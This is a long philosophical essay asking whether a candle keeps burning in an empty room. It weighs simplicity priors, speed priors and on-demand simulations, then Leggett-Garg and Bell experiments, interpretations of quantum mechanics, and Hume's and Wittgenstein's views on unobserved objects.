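We might still have grounds for preferring one of the languages. In a language for describing positions, masses and forces, "observed" needs a long definition. A programmer would have to specify which arrangements of particles count as a person who is awake, facing the right way and paying attention, and whether a newborn baby or a half-second glance is enough. That could easily take thousands of bits, which would make the odds against the rival far longer than a million to one. In a language whose basic words stand for experiences, defining "observed" might take almost no bits.

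Morse code uses a single dot for E, because E is common in English, and four signals for Q. We could choose our language for physics in a similar way, giving the shortest words to whatever we need most often to describe what people have seen. The laws of burning, falling and reflection contain no term for whether anyone is watching, so a very short word for "observed" would be wasted. This is a sensible way to choose a language, and it doesn't assume at the start that candles burn unseen. But it does assume that the language that best describes what we observe is also the right one for what we don't, which is close to Reichenbach's postulate of uniform causal laws.

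### Why should shorter theories be truer?

Even if everyone agreed on a language, someone could still ask why a shorter account should be more likely to be true. Van Fraassen held that simplicity makes a theory more valuable to us without making it more likely to be true. Defenders of simplicity have to rule out the possibility that virtues like simplicity are "merely practical bonbons", as the philosopher William Lycan puts it in a passage quoted in Beebe's *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*

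There is a small mathematical reason to favour short theories. The probabilities of competing theories cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 99 theories can each have a probability above 1%, and fewer than a million can each have a probability above one in a million. There are infinitely many possible programs but only a limited number below any given length, so under any prior, the probabilities must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. This holds only in the very long run, so someone could still give the vanishing candle the highest probability.

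Mathematicians have proved that Solomonoff's method eventually predicts well whenever some program generates the data. Sterkenburg doubts that this is because the method favors simplicity. The proof requires only that every theory in a very large class start with some probability above zero, however the probability is divided among them. A theory's starting probability $w$ affects only how quickly the method learns it. If we give forecasts a larger penalty when they gave a lower probability to what happened, the method's total penalty exceeds that theory's own by at most $-\log_2 w$. For a theory that starts with a probability of one in a million, this is about 20 bits, and after that the method does about as well as if it had known the theory from the beginning.

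A matched rival predicts just as well as the continuity hypothesis, so good predictions cannot show which of them deserved the higher prior. The frequent success of simple theories in science cannot show this either, because scientists judged those theories by what they implied about things people could observe.

Beebe suggests that sceptics need explanations as much as their opponents do. Suppose someone at a zoo believes they are looking at a zebra. The hypothesis that it is a lion contradicts this belief but gives them no reason to doubt it, because it does not explain the stripes. The hypothesis that it is a mule disguised as a zebra is much harder to dismiss, because it explains what they see. Beebe concludes that a sceptical hypothesis challenges our beliefs only if it explains our evidence well enough to compete with the ordinary explanation. A sceptic who relies on such a hypothesis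 can hardly say that good explanations are only a matter of taste.

This is a fair point against a sceptic who says that explanation never matters. But a sceptic can accept that a hypothesis has to account for the stripes and still deny that the simpler of two successful accounts is more probable. Accounting for the stripes improves a hypothesis's likelihood, whereas simplicity would have to affect its prior, and the zebra example does not show that it should. In an earlier article, *The abductivist reply to skepticism*, Beebe argues that most attempts to defeat scepticism by appealing to the best explanation fail, and that only rationalist versions, which appeal to what we can know without relying on experience, can survive.

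But someone who never preferred simpler theories would struggle to justify ordinary predictions. "Candles burn at 2 cm an hour" and "candles burn at 2 cm an hour until next Monday, and at 5 cm an hour from then on" both fit everything people have seen so far. Nearly everyone bets on the first, simply because the second adds an exception that nothing supports. Somebody who makes that bet about next Monday but refuses to make a similar one about an empty room should explain why exceptions are improbable in one case and not in the other. They can answer that they will find out about Monday, which is true, but the bet was reasonable before they found out.

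### What if computing time costs something?

Solomonoff's measure ignores how long a program takes to run. Schmidhuber proposed a different one, the speed prior, on which all the outputs that take longer than a time $t$ to compute share a total probability that is at most inversely proportional to $t$. Roughly speaking, doubling the running time halves the probability, so it costs as much as one extra bit. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* connects this prior to a measure called Levin complexity, which adds the two costs together:

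$$Kt = l(p) + \log_2 t(p)$$

where $t(p)$ is the time that program $p$ takes. A 20-bit clause pays for itself on this measure if it makes the program about a million times faster.

The rival program described above would save no time. It works out the height of the candle throughout the evening, as the ordinary program does, and then leaves the candle out of the room. To save time, it would have to do nothing while the room was empty and catch up when somebody came back. This is easy for the height, because one multiplication can replace simulating three hours of burning. But the soot on the ceiling, the curve on the thermometer's paper and the drips down one side of the wax must also look exactly as they would after a real evening with its draughts. If there is no shortcut for working these out, the program has to go through the evening moment by moment.

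Skipping saves much more computation when nobody will ever find a trace of what happened. People observe far less than a millionth of what goes on in the universe, and much of the rest may never affect what they do observe. The speed prior might therefore conflict with Schmidhuber's other idea, about apples falling on distant planets. It might favour a world in which the candle burns but there are no distant apples to fall, because the program never computes them.

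Whether we should accept the speed prior depends on why a world that takes longer to compute should be less probable. Schmidhuber argues that the universe may be the output of a computation, and that a "Great Programmer" with limited resources would choose the fastest way to run it. Without such a computer, it is hard to see why computing time should matter. Schmidhuber predicts from this idea that the probability of the universe lasting $2^n$ times as long as it already has is at most $2^{-n}$, that apparently random events such as radioactive decays come from a simple hidden formula, and that large quantum computers will not work well. A large quantum computer that did work well would be evidence against this prior, so observation can help us choose a prior, even though it cannot directly test the matched rival.

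### Simulations that fill in detail on demand

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave people a reason to take the idea of a limited computer seriously. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* summarises the argument that if technology ever allows people to simulate entire worlds, there may be vast numbers of simulated worlds and only one real one, and therefore many more people inside simulations than outside. Bostrom also suggested that a simulation could leave out details until somebody was about to notice them. Unlike most hypotheses on which unobserved things are missing, this one explains why they are missing, since the computer has limited power.

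Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017), in *On testing the simulation theory*, compare this to video games such as No Man's Sky, which offers players over 18 quintillion planets by creating each one only when a player can see it. They also apply the idea to the tree in the forest. If no player is there, the fall is only part of the computer's internal calculation, and the mould, termites and rats' nest inside the trunk appear when somebody comes to look. In this version, the unseen tree does not vanish completely, because the computer still keeps track of its fall.

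In a *Scientific American* interview quoted in Boing Boing's *New research* (2020), Houman Owhadi, one of the four, says that a simulation with infinite computing power could be made as realistic as desired, and we would never notice. People can find evidence of a simulation only if the computer has limited resources and uses shortcuts that sometimes show. In the terms used for the candle, a perfect simulation is a matched rival, and one with visible shortcuts is a simple rival.

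The proposed tests use an experiment in which physicists send particles one at a time towards a screen with two slits. If nothing detects which slit each particle goes through, the particles build up a pattern of stripes behind the slits. If a detector records the slit, the stripes disappear. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the stripes depend on whether the slit information is available to an experimenter when the pattern is observed. They propose leaving the detectors on but unplugging the cables to the recording device. In another version, a computer saves each run's slit data on one USB drive and its pattern on another, and someone destroys half of the slit drives beyond recovery before anyone looks at the patterns. If Campbell and colleagues are right, the stripes should appear whenever the slit data is unavailable.

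Standard quantum theory predicts no stripes in either version, because the particle has already interacted with the detector, and what people do with the cable or the drive afterwards makes no difference. Finding no stripes would therefore count against this particular rule for when a simulation fills in detail, but not against a simulation that calculated what detectors do whether or not anyone read them. Finding stripes would show that something is wrong with quantum theory, but physicists would have other explanations to consider before a simulation. The rule is also peculiar, because Campbell and colleagues say that slit data on a USB drive should remove the stripes while the same data in a second experimenter's memory should not, even though the second experimenter is a player and the drive is not.

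A different kind of argument concerns how much energy a simulation would need. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that storing and erasing information takes energy. Simulating the whole visible universe down to the smallest meaningful length in physics would take more energy than the universe contains. Simulating only the Earth in that much detail would require converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy to start, and about as much energy again for every step. After about a million steps, the total would match the energy in the entire mass of the Milky Way, according to the passage quoted in IFLScience's *New study rules out popular version of the simulation hypothesis*.

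Vazza also considers a simulation of the Earth with only as much detail as our experiments can reveal. Seismic waves give us a very coarse picture of the planet's interior, but the simulation would still need fine detail all the way down, because very energetic neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, pass through the Earth and reach a detector at the South Pole. Storing that much information would take only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but Vazza finds that even a computer made from a black hole could not run the simulation fast enough.

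These estimates are a serious problem for the idea that our descendants could simulate a whole planet in a universe like this one, but much less of one for a simulation that works on demand. Vazza's less demanding version of Earth has the same fine detail everywhere at all times, whereas an on-demand simulation could work out what lies along a neutrino's path when the detector registers one, and leave the rest of the planet's interior blank. Vazza also accepts that a universe with very different physics might be able to simulate ours. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary in the same journal, and the related newsletter post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* praises the calculation but argues that it fails to address the basic premise of Bostrom's hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, had already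 recommended criticizing the simulation hypothesis as unfalsifiable rather than as falsified.

If no test can exclude an on-demand simulation, its prior probability matters a good deal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that we live in a simulation with limited resources, and that half of such simulations would leave out the contents of empty rooms. This person should think there is a 0.5% chance that there was no candle at half past nine, which makes the odds in favour of the candle 199 to 1. Those odds are still a good reason to believe the candle was there, but they are far below a million to one, entirely because this person takes seriously the idea that something might have a motive for leaving the candle out.

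## What do quantum experiments show about unmeasured states?

During a walk around 1950, Albert Einstein asked the physicist Abraham Pais whether Pais really believed that the moon exists only when he looks at it. Einstein had no doubt that it exists all the time, but he thought most of his colleagues had accepted a theory that made this hard to claim.

The argument from simplicity relied on the laws of nature having no term for whether anyone is watching. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light, seems to have one. Textbooks give the theory two rules. While nothing measures a system, its quantum state changes smoothly and can become a superposition, a combination of states such as "here" and "there" that nobody ever sees together. When someone measures the system, they find only one of those states, with a probability given by the theory, and the quantum state jumps to match, which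 physicists call collapse. If collapse happened only when a person looked, objects in an empty room could remain in superpositions.

In quantum physics, measurement means a physical interaction that leaves a trace of a system's state on something else, such as a detector, a flash of light or a passing molecule of air. Most interpretations of quantum theory do not require a conscious observer. A candle's surroundings therefore measure it all the time, even when it is unobserved, meaning that nobody is perceiving it.

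### Ions that change less when probed

In 1990 Wayne Itano and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology showed that frequent measurement can prevent a change. They held about 5,000 beryllium ions in a trap and applied a radio signal for a quarter of a second, just long enough to move every ion from one energy level to a higher one. While the signal was on, they sent in short flashes of ultraviolet light. Only ions in the lower level scatter this light, so each flash measures which level the ions are in.

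If there are $n$ equally spaced flashes, with the last one at the end, quantum theory gives the probability of finding an ion in the upper level as

$$P(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \cos^n(\pi/n)\right]$$

Quantum theory predicts a 100% chance that an ion will have changed state if a single flash of laser light measures it at the end. The chance drops to 50% with two flashes, 13% with 16 and 4% with 64. The figures Itano's team measured fell in the same way.

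This happens because quantum changes start slowly. Halving a short interval cuts the chance of a transition during it to about a quarter of what it was, and each flash makes the ion start again. With 64 flashes, the chance in each interval is about 0.06%, so the total chance is less than 4%. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a flying arrow never moves.

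Probing the ions can change what they do, whether or not anyone sees the scattered light. A person who peered into the trap with the ultraviolet lamp off would change nothing. The flashes affect the ions by the same laws that govern light and atoms elsewhere, and researchers found the effect by ordinary means, comparing ions they probed often with ions they probed only at the end. The claim that ions behave differently when nothing probes them is much like a simple rival hypothesis about the candle, but it turned out to be true.

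### What Bell's theorem rules out

Einstein hoped that measurements reveal definite properties that particles had all along. In 1964 the Northern Irish physicist John Bell found a way to test this idea together with two other assumptions. David Mermin's 1985 article *Is the Moon There When Nobody Looks?* gives a simple version of Bell's argument, which works with photons as follows.

A source sends two photons to distant laboratories. Each laboratory randomly sets a polarising filter to 0°, 60° or 120°. When the two angles match, either both photons pass or both stop. Matching instructions carried from the source, such as "pass at 0°, pass at 60°, stop at 120°", would explain this. At least two of the three angles must then share the same instruction, pass or stop. There are three possible pairs of different angles, so when the laboratories pick different angles, the photons would agree at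 least a third of the time. Quantum theory predicts that they agree only a quarter of the time, since $\cos^2 60° = 1/4$.

Physicists test a related inequality that allows for imperfect equipment. Quanta Magazine's *‘Metaphysical Experiments’ Probe Our Hidden Assumptions About Reality* describes the first test, which John Clauser and Stuart Freedman carried out in a Berkeley basement in 1972. The results agreed with quantum theory, as did those of later tests, including three in 2015 that each closed the main loopholes at once. Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics with Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger for this work.

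These experiments rule out a combination of three claims: that the results exist before anyone measures the photons, that nothing in one laboratory instantly affects what happens in the other (locality), and that the laboratories choose their angles freely, with no hidden link to the photons. Giving up any one of these is enough to account for the results, so the experiments alone do not show that photons lack definite properties until they are measured. Bell pointed out that David Bohm's theory keeps definite properties and gives up locality. *The conception of reality in Quantum Mechanics* (2017) describes it as ironic that people later used Bell's theorem to argue against theories like Bohm's.

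### Three looks at one thing

Bell's theorem compares results in two places, but the question about the fire concerns one thing between two looks. In 1985, Anthony Leggett and Anupam Garg found an inequality for this case, in a paper subtitled *Is the flux there when nobody looks?* The flux is the magnetic field through a small superconducting ring, in which a current can flow clockwise or anticlockwise without resistance.

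*Leggett-Garg Inequalities* (Emary, Lambert and Nori, 2013) describes two assumptions that Leggett and Garg made, together called macrorealism. The first is that a large object that can be in two clearly different states is always in one or the other. The second is that it is possible in principle to find out which state the object is in without disturbing it. Their proof also assumes that a result cannot depend on what people measure later, which hardly anyone disputes.

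Let $Q$ be +1 when the current flows clockwise and −1 when it flows anticlockwise, and consider its values at three times, $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$. Write $C_{12}$ for the average of $Q_1 \times Q_2$ over many runs. It is 1 if the two values always agree, −1 if they always differ, and 0 if they agree half the time. The Leggett–Garg inequality is then

$$K = C_{12} + C_{23} - C_{13} \le 1$$

To prove it, we can work through the possible values on a single run:

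| $Q_1, Q_2, Q_3$ | $Q_1Q_2$ | $Q_2Q_3$ | $Q_1Q_3$ | $Q_1Q_2 + Q_2Q_3 - Q_1Q_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +, +, − | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| +, −, + | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| +, −, − | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Reversing every sign gives the other four possibilities, with the same totals. Every run gives 1 or −3, so the average cannot be more than 1. *Leggett-Garg Inequality Violations Bound Quantum Fisher Information* (2026) points out that the same limit holds for quantities that can take any value from −1 to +1.

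However, experimenters look only twice in each run, and they get the three averages from three separate sets of runs. The proof works for these averages only if both parts of macrorealism hold, meaning that $Q$ had a value at the time when nobody looked and that looking then would not have changed the rest of the run.

Quantum theory allows more. For a system that swings steadily between the two states, the correlation between looks separated by a time $\tau$ is $\cos \Omega\tau$, where $\Omega$ measures how fast it swings. With equal gaps,

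$$K = 2\cos \Omega\tau - \cos 2\Omega\tau$$

If $\Omega\tau$ is 60°, then $K = 2 \times 0.5 - (-0.5) = 1.5$. No other gap gives a larger value, because with $c = \cos \Omega\tau$ the formula becomes $K = 1.5 - 2(c - 0.5)^2$, which is greatest when $c$ is 0.5.

If $Q$ is the position of a switch, a correlation of 0.5 means that the switch is in the same position at both looks on 75% of runs and in different positions on 25%. If its position differs on 25% of runs between the first and second times, and on 25% between the second and third, it can differ between the first and third on at most 50%. Quantum theory predicts that it differs on 75%.

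### What the experiments found

Researchers announced the first measured violation in 2010, and many others followed. These are some of the main ones:

| System | Result | What a macrorealist can still say |
|---|---|---|
| A superconducting circuit (2010) | $K$ above 1 at a single data point | The continuous measurement disturbed the circuit. |
| Phosphorus atoms in silicon (2012) | Violation of the inequality | The measurement affected hidden variables that nobody tracks. |
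| Single caesium atoms (2015) | Violation by about six standard deviations | Removing some of the atoms affected the rest in a hidden way. |
| Neutrinos (2016) | Violation by more than six standard deviations | Nobody looked at the same neutrino twice. |
| A superconducting flux circuit (2016) | Violation of a related condition by about 84 standard deviations | The circuit was in a definite state that the control tests missed. |

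Most of these systems are small. Experiments on neutrinos and single atoms test whether small things have definite states, which matters for realism in general but provides little evidence about objects as large as moons. The 2010 circuit was big enough to see, and one commentator wrote "no moon there" about the result, but Emary and colleagues report a later analysis showing that the two states involved were not very different on a large scale.

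The neutrino test also needed an extra assumption. Neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel. Joseph Formaggio and colleagues used data from a beam sent 735 km from Fermilab, near Chicago, to a mine in Minnesota. Detecting a neutrino destroys it, so they compared neutrinos of different energies instead of measuring the same ones at different times. They assumed that a correlation between two moments depends only on the time between them. As *Enhanced violation of Leggett-Garg Inequality in three flavour neutrino oscillations* (2020) explains, researchers can use this assumption, called stationarity, in place of the assumption that measurement doesn't disturb the system. The result therefore doesn't challenge someone who rejects stationarity.

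The figure of 1.5 applies to two-state systems measured in the standard way. *Enhanced violations of Leggett-Garg inequalities in an experimental three-level system* (2017) reports a value of 1.97 ± 0.06 for a three-state system. *Probing the extreme quantum violation of the Leggett-Garg inequality* (2026) discusses a recent claim that 1.5 was exceeded by putting the system through a superposition of two different processes between measurements.

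Researchers have also run tests over the internet on a public IBM processor with five qubits, the two-state quantum systems that are the basic units of a quantum computer. They used one qubit as the system and the others to measure it, as *Leggett-Garg Macrorealism and temporal correlations* (2022) describes. *Testing time order and Leggett-Garg inequalities with noninvasive measurements* (2025) continues this work on public machines, and *How "Quantum" is your Quantum Computer?* (2025) uses violations of macrorealism as a benchmark for quantum computers. Most people in this field now assume the violations will appear and use them to check their equipment.

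### Did the looking do it?

A violation could simply mean that the measurement disturbed the system. In the switch example, when nobody checks the switch at the second time, it ends up in a different position from where it began on 75% of runs. If it always has a definite position, and changes during the first interval on only 25% of runs, it must change during the second interval on at least 50%. When somebody does check it at the second time, it changes afterwards on only 25% of runs. So a switch that always had a definite position could give $K = 1.5$ if checking it halved its chance of moving afterwards. Itano's ions show that measurement can have this kind of effect.

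Physicists call this the clumsiness loophole. Leggett and Garg proposed to narrow it with ideal negative measurements. Someone who knows that a cat is either in the kitchen or in the hall can look into the kitchen, find no cat, and conclude that it is in the hall without having gone near it. Similarly, experimenters can use a detector that responds only if the system is in the +1 state. When it does not respond, they know the system is in the −1 state, although the detector has not touched it. They keep only those runs, then repeat the experiment with a detector for the other state.

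*EPR Paradox, Bell Inequalities and Peculiarities of Quantum Correlations* (2025) describes the silicon test, in which one spin served as a detector for another. The detector flipped if the other spin was in one state and did nothing if it was in the opposite state. The experimenters used only the runs in which the detector had not flipped.

*Ideal negative measurements in quantum walks disprove theories based on classical trajectories* (2014) describes caesium atoms that took four steps along a row of traps made of light. At each step an atom could go left or right depending on its spin, which gave 16 possible paths. To find out where an atom was partway through, the experimenters carried off any atom in one spin state and left the others alone. An atom that was still there at the end must have been in the other state, and nobody had moved it. *Quantum Walks With Neutral Atoms* (2015) compares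 the equipment to a conveyor belt that moves only one of the two spin states.

A macrorealist can still maintain that the atoms always followed definite paths, but must then accept that something about the removal affected atoms that nobody moved. *Discrete-event simulation of quantum walks* (2020) describes a computer model that reproduces the results of this experiment, although every simulated particle has a definite path and can easily be measured without being touched. The experiment therefore excludes definite-path theories in which an undetected atom behaves exactly as it would have if nobody had measured anything, but it does not exclude every theory with definite paths.

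Checking the detector does not close the loophole either. An experimenter could measure a system twice in quick succession and get the same answer each time. As Emary and colleagues point out, this shows that the first measurement did not change $Q$ straight away, but it might still have changed something hidden that affects $Q$ later. Bell tests are better protected because, if the two laboratories are far enough apart, light cannot travel between them in time, so relativity rules out any ordinary signal. Relativity does not rule out an earlier measurement affecting a later one on the same system.

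In *A strict experimental test of macroscopic realism in a superconducting flux qubit*, Knee, Kakuyanagi and colleagues (2016) tried to measure the clumsiness of their measurement instead of assuming it was zero. Their circuit had two states, $g$ and $e$, which they could identify reliably. They prepared it in $g$ many times, applied a measurement pulse partway through some of the runs, and recorded how much the pulse changed the average final result. They did the same for $e$, and then for a superposition of the two.

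If the superposition were just $g$ on some runs and $e$ on others, the effect of the pulse should fall between its effects on $g$ and on $e$. It fell outside that range by 0.063, on a scale where the final result is +1 or −1. With seven million trials for each data point, that difference was about 84 standard deviations. Knee and colleagues compare the superposition to several hundred thousand electron spins pointing in opposite directions at once. The currents involved kept their quantum behaviour for about ten billionths of a second.

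This is hard to explain as ordinary clumsiness. As they acknowledge, it remains possible that preparing a "superposition" puts the circuit in a definite state other than $g$ or $e$, which the pulse disturbs more easily. But then the circuit would not always be in one of the two states we can find it in, contrary to macrorealism about those states.

Leggett thought that if an object has a definite state, it must be possible to measure it without disturbing it. Bohm's theory is a counterexample, since its particles always have positions and measurement unavoidably affects them. So we should conclude either that these systems had no definite state between measurements or that measuring them always disturbed them. This still tells us more about what happens between measurements than Stace's argument would lead anyone to expect, because macrorealism, a hypothesis about unmeasured objects, turned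 out to have consequences for measurement results.

### Filling in the missing values

In 1938 Reichenbach thought that the same causal laws could cover observed and unobserved things, even in quantum mechanics. He had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Philosophic Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* in 1944. He wrote that whether any way of filling in unmeasured values preserves ordinary causal laws "depends on the structure of the physical world", and he concluded that none does for atoms and electrons.

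The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* illustrates the problem with electrons and two slits. Suppose an electron is a particle and goes through the left slit. Where it can land depends on whether the right slit is open, although it never went near the right slit. Suppose instead that it is a wave and goes through both. A detector beside the left slit then finds either a whole electron or nothing, and if it finds one, the part of the wave at the right slit has to vanish at once. Reichenbach called such effects causal anomalies. We can avoid them in any one experiment by choosing either the particle or the wave description, but neither description avoids them in every experiment.

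Reichenbach thought that only accounts that leave some unmeasured values unspecified could avoid anomalies. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg treated statements about unmeasured values as meaningless. Reichenbach did not want meaningless statements in physics, so he gave them a third truth value, "indeterminate". According to *Causality, Bell's theorem, and Ontic Definiteness* (2011), it is not clear that this removes the anomalies, because Reichenbach did not say what would count as an anomaly with three truth values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that he did not discuss the measurement problem, which is how a smoothly changing quantum state could lead to a single result on a dial.

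Most interpretations today are attempts to solve the measurement problem. The philosopher Tim Maudlin described it as a conflict between three claims: that the quantum state gives a complete description of a system, that it always changes smoothly, and that measurements have single, definite results. In Bohmian mechanics, the quantum state is incomplete because particles also have exact positions. In collapse theories, the state does not always change smoothly, because superpositions break down without anybody measuring them. In many-worlds theories, measurements do not have single results, because every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. QBism avoids the conflict by treating a quantum state as one person's expectations about what they will experience.

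| Interpretation | An electron that nothing is measuring | A candle in an empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | It has an exact position, and a wave guides it. | Its particles have the positions of a burning candle. |
| Many worlds | It is in a superposition, and all parts of it are real. | It is burning in almost every branch, with slightly different drips. |
| Collapse theories | It usually stays in a superposition for a very long time. | It has a definite state, because large objects collapse almost at once. |
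| QBism | The theory gives a person odds on what a measurement would show. | A person should be almost certain of finding it alight. |

In the best-known collapse theory, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986, a single particle collapses about once every $10^{16}$ seconds, or 300 million years. A candle contains more than $10^{25}$ protons and neutrons, so it would undergo over a billion collapses a second, and each one would give the whole candle a definite position.

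Reichenbach's conclusion has held up fairly well. Bohmian mechanics gives every particle a definite position, even when no one measures it, and its electrons respond to slits they never pass through. In *The Representation of Nature in Physics*, van Fraassen describes it as something like determinism without causality. Many-worlds theories may escape Reichenbach's conclusion, but only because they do not fill in the gaps in his sense, which means giving each quantity a single value.

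An electron could exist between measurements even if it has no definite position then. Van Fraassen discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's view that position and momentum belong to an electron only in combination with the apparatus that measures it. Grünbaum held that the electron must also have some properties of its own, or there would be no clear sense in which it exists unobserved. Its mass and charge are good candidates, since they are the same for every electron and in every measurement.

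### Wigner and his friends

Some physicists have also questioned whether a result that one person has seen is a fact for everyone. In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures an electron's spin and finds that it is "up". Wigner stands outside and applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, so he describes the friend and the electron as together in a superposition of "up, and the friend saw up" and "down, and the friend saw down". In principle, an experiment on the laboratory could show effects of this superposition. Wigner concluded that conscious minds must cause collapse, but by the 1980s he no longer believed this.

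In 2018 the physicist Časlav Brukner combined the Wigner's friend story with Bell's theorem, using two friends in separate laboratories and a Wigner outside each one. Eric Cavalcanti and colleagues proved a stronger version in 2020. As Quanta Magazine explains, if quantum theory correctly predicts what the two Wigners would find, we must give up at least one of locality, a free choice of what to measure, and the claim that a result one person observes is a fact for everyone. After Bell's theorem, people could still say that results do not exist until a measurement, but that does not help here because the friends have already made their measurements. Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner reached a related contradiction by assuming that people use quantum theory to reason about one another's results.

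Nobody has carried out the experiment with a person as the friend, since it would require isolating someone so well that no particle carried information about the result outside. Researchers have done versions with photons as the friends, to which Maudlin responded, "Nobody thinks a photon is an observer". The calculations may well be right, but they depend on quantum theory applying to people in the same way as to photons, and under collapse theories it doesn't.

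Even if the assumption holds and observed results are not facts for everyone, this could undermine a guest's testimony about the candle only if the room were perfectly sealed. In that case, the flame the guest saw might be a fact only for the guest. In an ordinary room, a neighbour who touches the warm chimney has already received traces of what happened inside, and so has the neighbour's wall.

### Back to the empty room

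*Quantum coherence and Leggett-Garg inequality* (2026) calculates that a violation can appear only if the gap between measurements is shorter than the system's decoherence time, which is roughly how long a superposition keeps its distinctive effects before interactions with the surroundings spoil them. The decoherence time was about ten billionths of a second for the flux circuit, which Knee and colleagues cooled to within a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero. A candle at room temperature has no such protection from its surroundings. Air molecules hit every square centimetre of it about $3 \times 10^{23}$ times a second, and how each one bounces off depends on where the wax is. The candle also lights up the walls. In the physicist's sense, the room measures the candle continuously, whether or not a person is in it.

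Even if Wigner had been right in 1961 that only a conscious mind can cause collapse, the candle would not vanish under quantum theory. Suppose nobody enters the room from eight until eleven. The candle's quantum state would keep changing smoothly. By half past nine, it would be a superposition of slightly different flames and drips, and almost all of it would consist of states in which a candle about 17 cm tall is burning. We might hesitate to say exactly what such a candle is like, but it would be much less accurate to say that nothing is there.

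None of these experiments counts against a matched rival about the candle, and its defender may even claim some support from physics. The defender could argue that physicists once assumed unmeasured things behave just like measured ones and were wrong about electrons, so perhaps we are also wrong about candles.

This is a reasonable warning against treating the continuity hypothesis as obvious, but the comparison does little to support the rival hypothesis. Physicists changed their minds because experiments gave results that definite states and harmless measurements would not have produced, and no experiment with candles has done so. The laws they adopted do not mention people. Reichenbach found that the rule about uniform causal laws cannot be kept for electrons. It could have failed for candles too, but it works for them without anomalies.

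To make the candle vanish when no one is looking, a doubter needs a rule that things vanish whenever no *person* is observing them, and there is no short way to state that rule in quantum theory. The doubter could still borrow the word "measurement" from the textbooks and propose that things vanish whenever nothing is measuring them. That clause might take very few bits, because "measurement" is a short word there, but the air measures the candle all evening, so the candle would stay where it is.

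## Does the belief need evidence at all?

Some people defend the belief that a candle keeps burning when no one is watching by saying that simple laws are more likely to be true. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to accept, as this argument does, that the belief needs a defence.

Hume began his discussion of the senses by saying that we may well ask what causes us to believe in bodies, but that it is "in vain to ask, Whether there be body or not". He said we have to take their existence for granted in all our reasoning. He thought that nature had left even a sceptic who can't defend the belief no choice but to hold it, because the matter was too important to depend on our uncertain arguments.

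Being unable to drop a belief doesn't make the belief true or give anyone a reason to think it is, though it may be pointless to tell people to drop a belief when they can't. A passenger who is terrified of flying may be unable to stop believing that the plane will crash, but that belief is almost always false.

The belief that nature forces on us is also very general. I can't seriously doubt that there are things in the rooms I have left, but I can easily doubt that the candle is still burning, because a draught may have blown it out. People often change their minds about how unwatched things behave, for instance when milk goes sour sooner than they expected. Hume's remark fits our belief that unseen things exist much better than our beliefs about how they behave.

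### A table that nobody is watching

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (2025) is the latest edition of notes he wrote between late 1949 and 27 April 1951, two days before he died. The notes grew out of conversations with his former pupil Norman Malcolm about two papers by the philosopher G. E. Moore, *Proof of an External World* (1939) and an earlier defence of common sense.

In remark 214, Wittgenstein asks what prevents him from supposing that a table vanishes, or changes its shape and colour, when no one is observing it, and then changes back when somebody looks. We feel like answering, "But who is going to suppose such a thing!" In remark 215 he adds that the idea of "agreement with reality" has no clear application here. If I say there are six eggs in a box, I can open the box and compare what I said with the eggs. Nothing I could do would count as making such a comparison for the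 unobserved table.

This can sound like verificationism, in which case it has the same trouble with undetectable cakes. On another reading, the belief that the table stays put is a presupposition of any inquiry rather than a conclusion from it. Wittgenstein asks whether anyone ever tests whether a table remains in existence when nobody is paying attention to it, and observes that every test presupposes something untested. A person who measures a candle at eight and again at eleven assumes that the ruler did not shrink in the drawer. They could check it against a second ruler, but then they would be relying on that one. Wittgenstein compares such untested beliefs to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

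He also imagines a schoolboy who asks whether the table is still there when he turns round and nobody can see it. The teacher gets a little impatient and feels that this is not really a legitimate question. He thinks the teacher is right, and compares the boy to someone who has not learned how to look for things and who, when he doesn't find something in a drawer, keeps closing and reopening the drawer to see whether it is there now.

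Beliefs that people hold this firmly can still be false. One of Wittgenstein's favourite examples was that nobody had ever been on the moon, and he said that our whole system of physics forbids us to believe that anyone has. His notes were first published in 1969, the year people first walked there. He had partly allowed for this by comparing such beliefs to a riverbed, which can also shift, though more slowly than the water. He also suggested that if we found books vanishing from drawers under certain new circumstances, we would have to change our assumption that they stay there. So the belief in continuity, like any well-tested belief, could be refuted by the success of a simple rival. The exception is a matched rival, which predicts all the same observations as continuity and so leaves no difference for us to discover.

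But inquiry may not presuppose that matched rivals are false. Someone who believed a matched rival would measure candles and look for keys in drawers as we do, and would expect to find the same things. These activities require only that things turn out as if they had continued while unobserved. Wittgenstein noticed that the doubt would make no practical difference, and suggested that we could leave the doubter in peace. If he is right, people can inquire without the belief, so it can't be a hinge on which all inquiry depends.

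Unlike Hume, Wittgenstein considers whether objects change when unobserved, as well as whether they continue to exist. The table in his example might vanish or change its shape and colour. He also imagines a king brought up to believe that the world began with him. Moore could not prove the king wrong but might convert him, since a view's simplicity or symmetry sometimes persuades people to accept it. Wittgenstein leaves open whether these qualities should persuade them.

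### Is it the same candle?

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that the sceptic about unobserved things relies on the very belief that the sceptic questions. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We think of the world as a single space containing things that last through time.
2. Nobody watches everything continuously. To place what we saw before a break and what we see after it in one space, we must take some of the later things to be the very things we saw earlier.
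3. To take a thing seen now as the same thing that we saw earlier is to accept that it existed in between.
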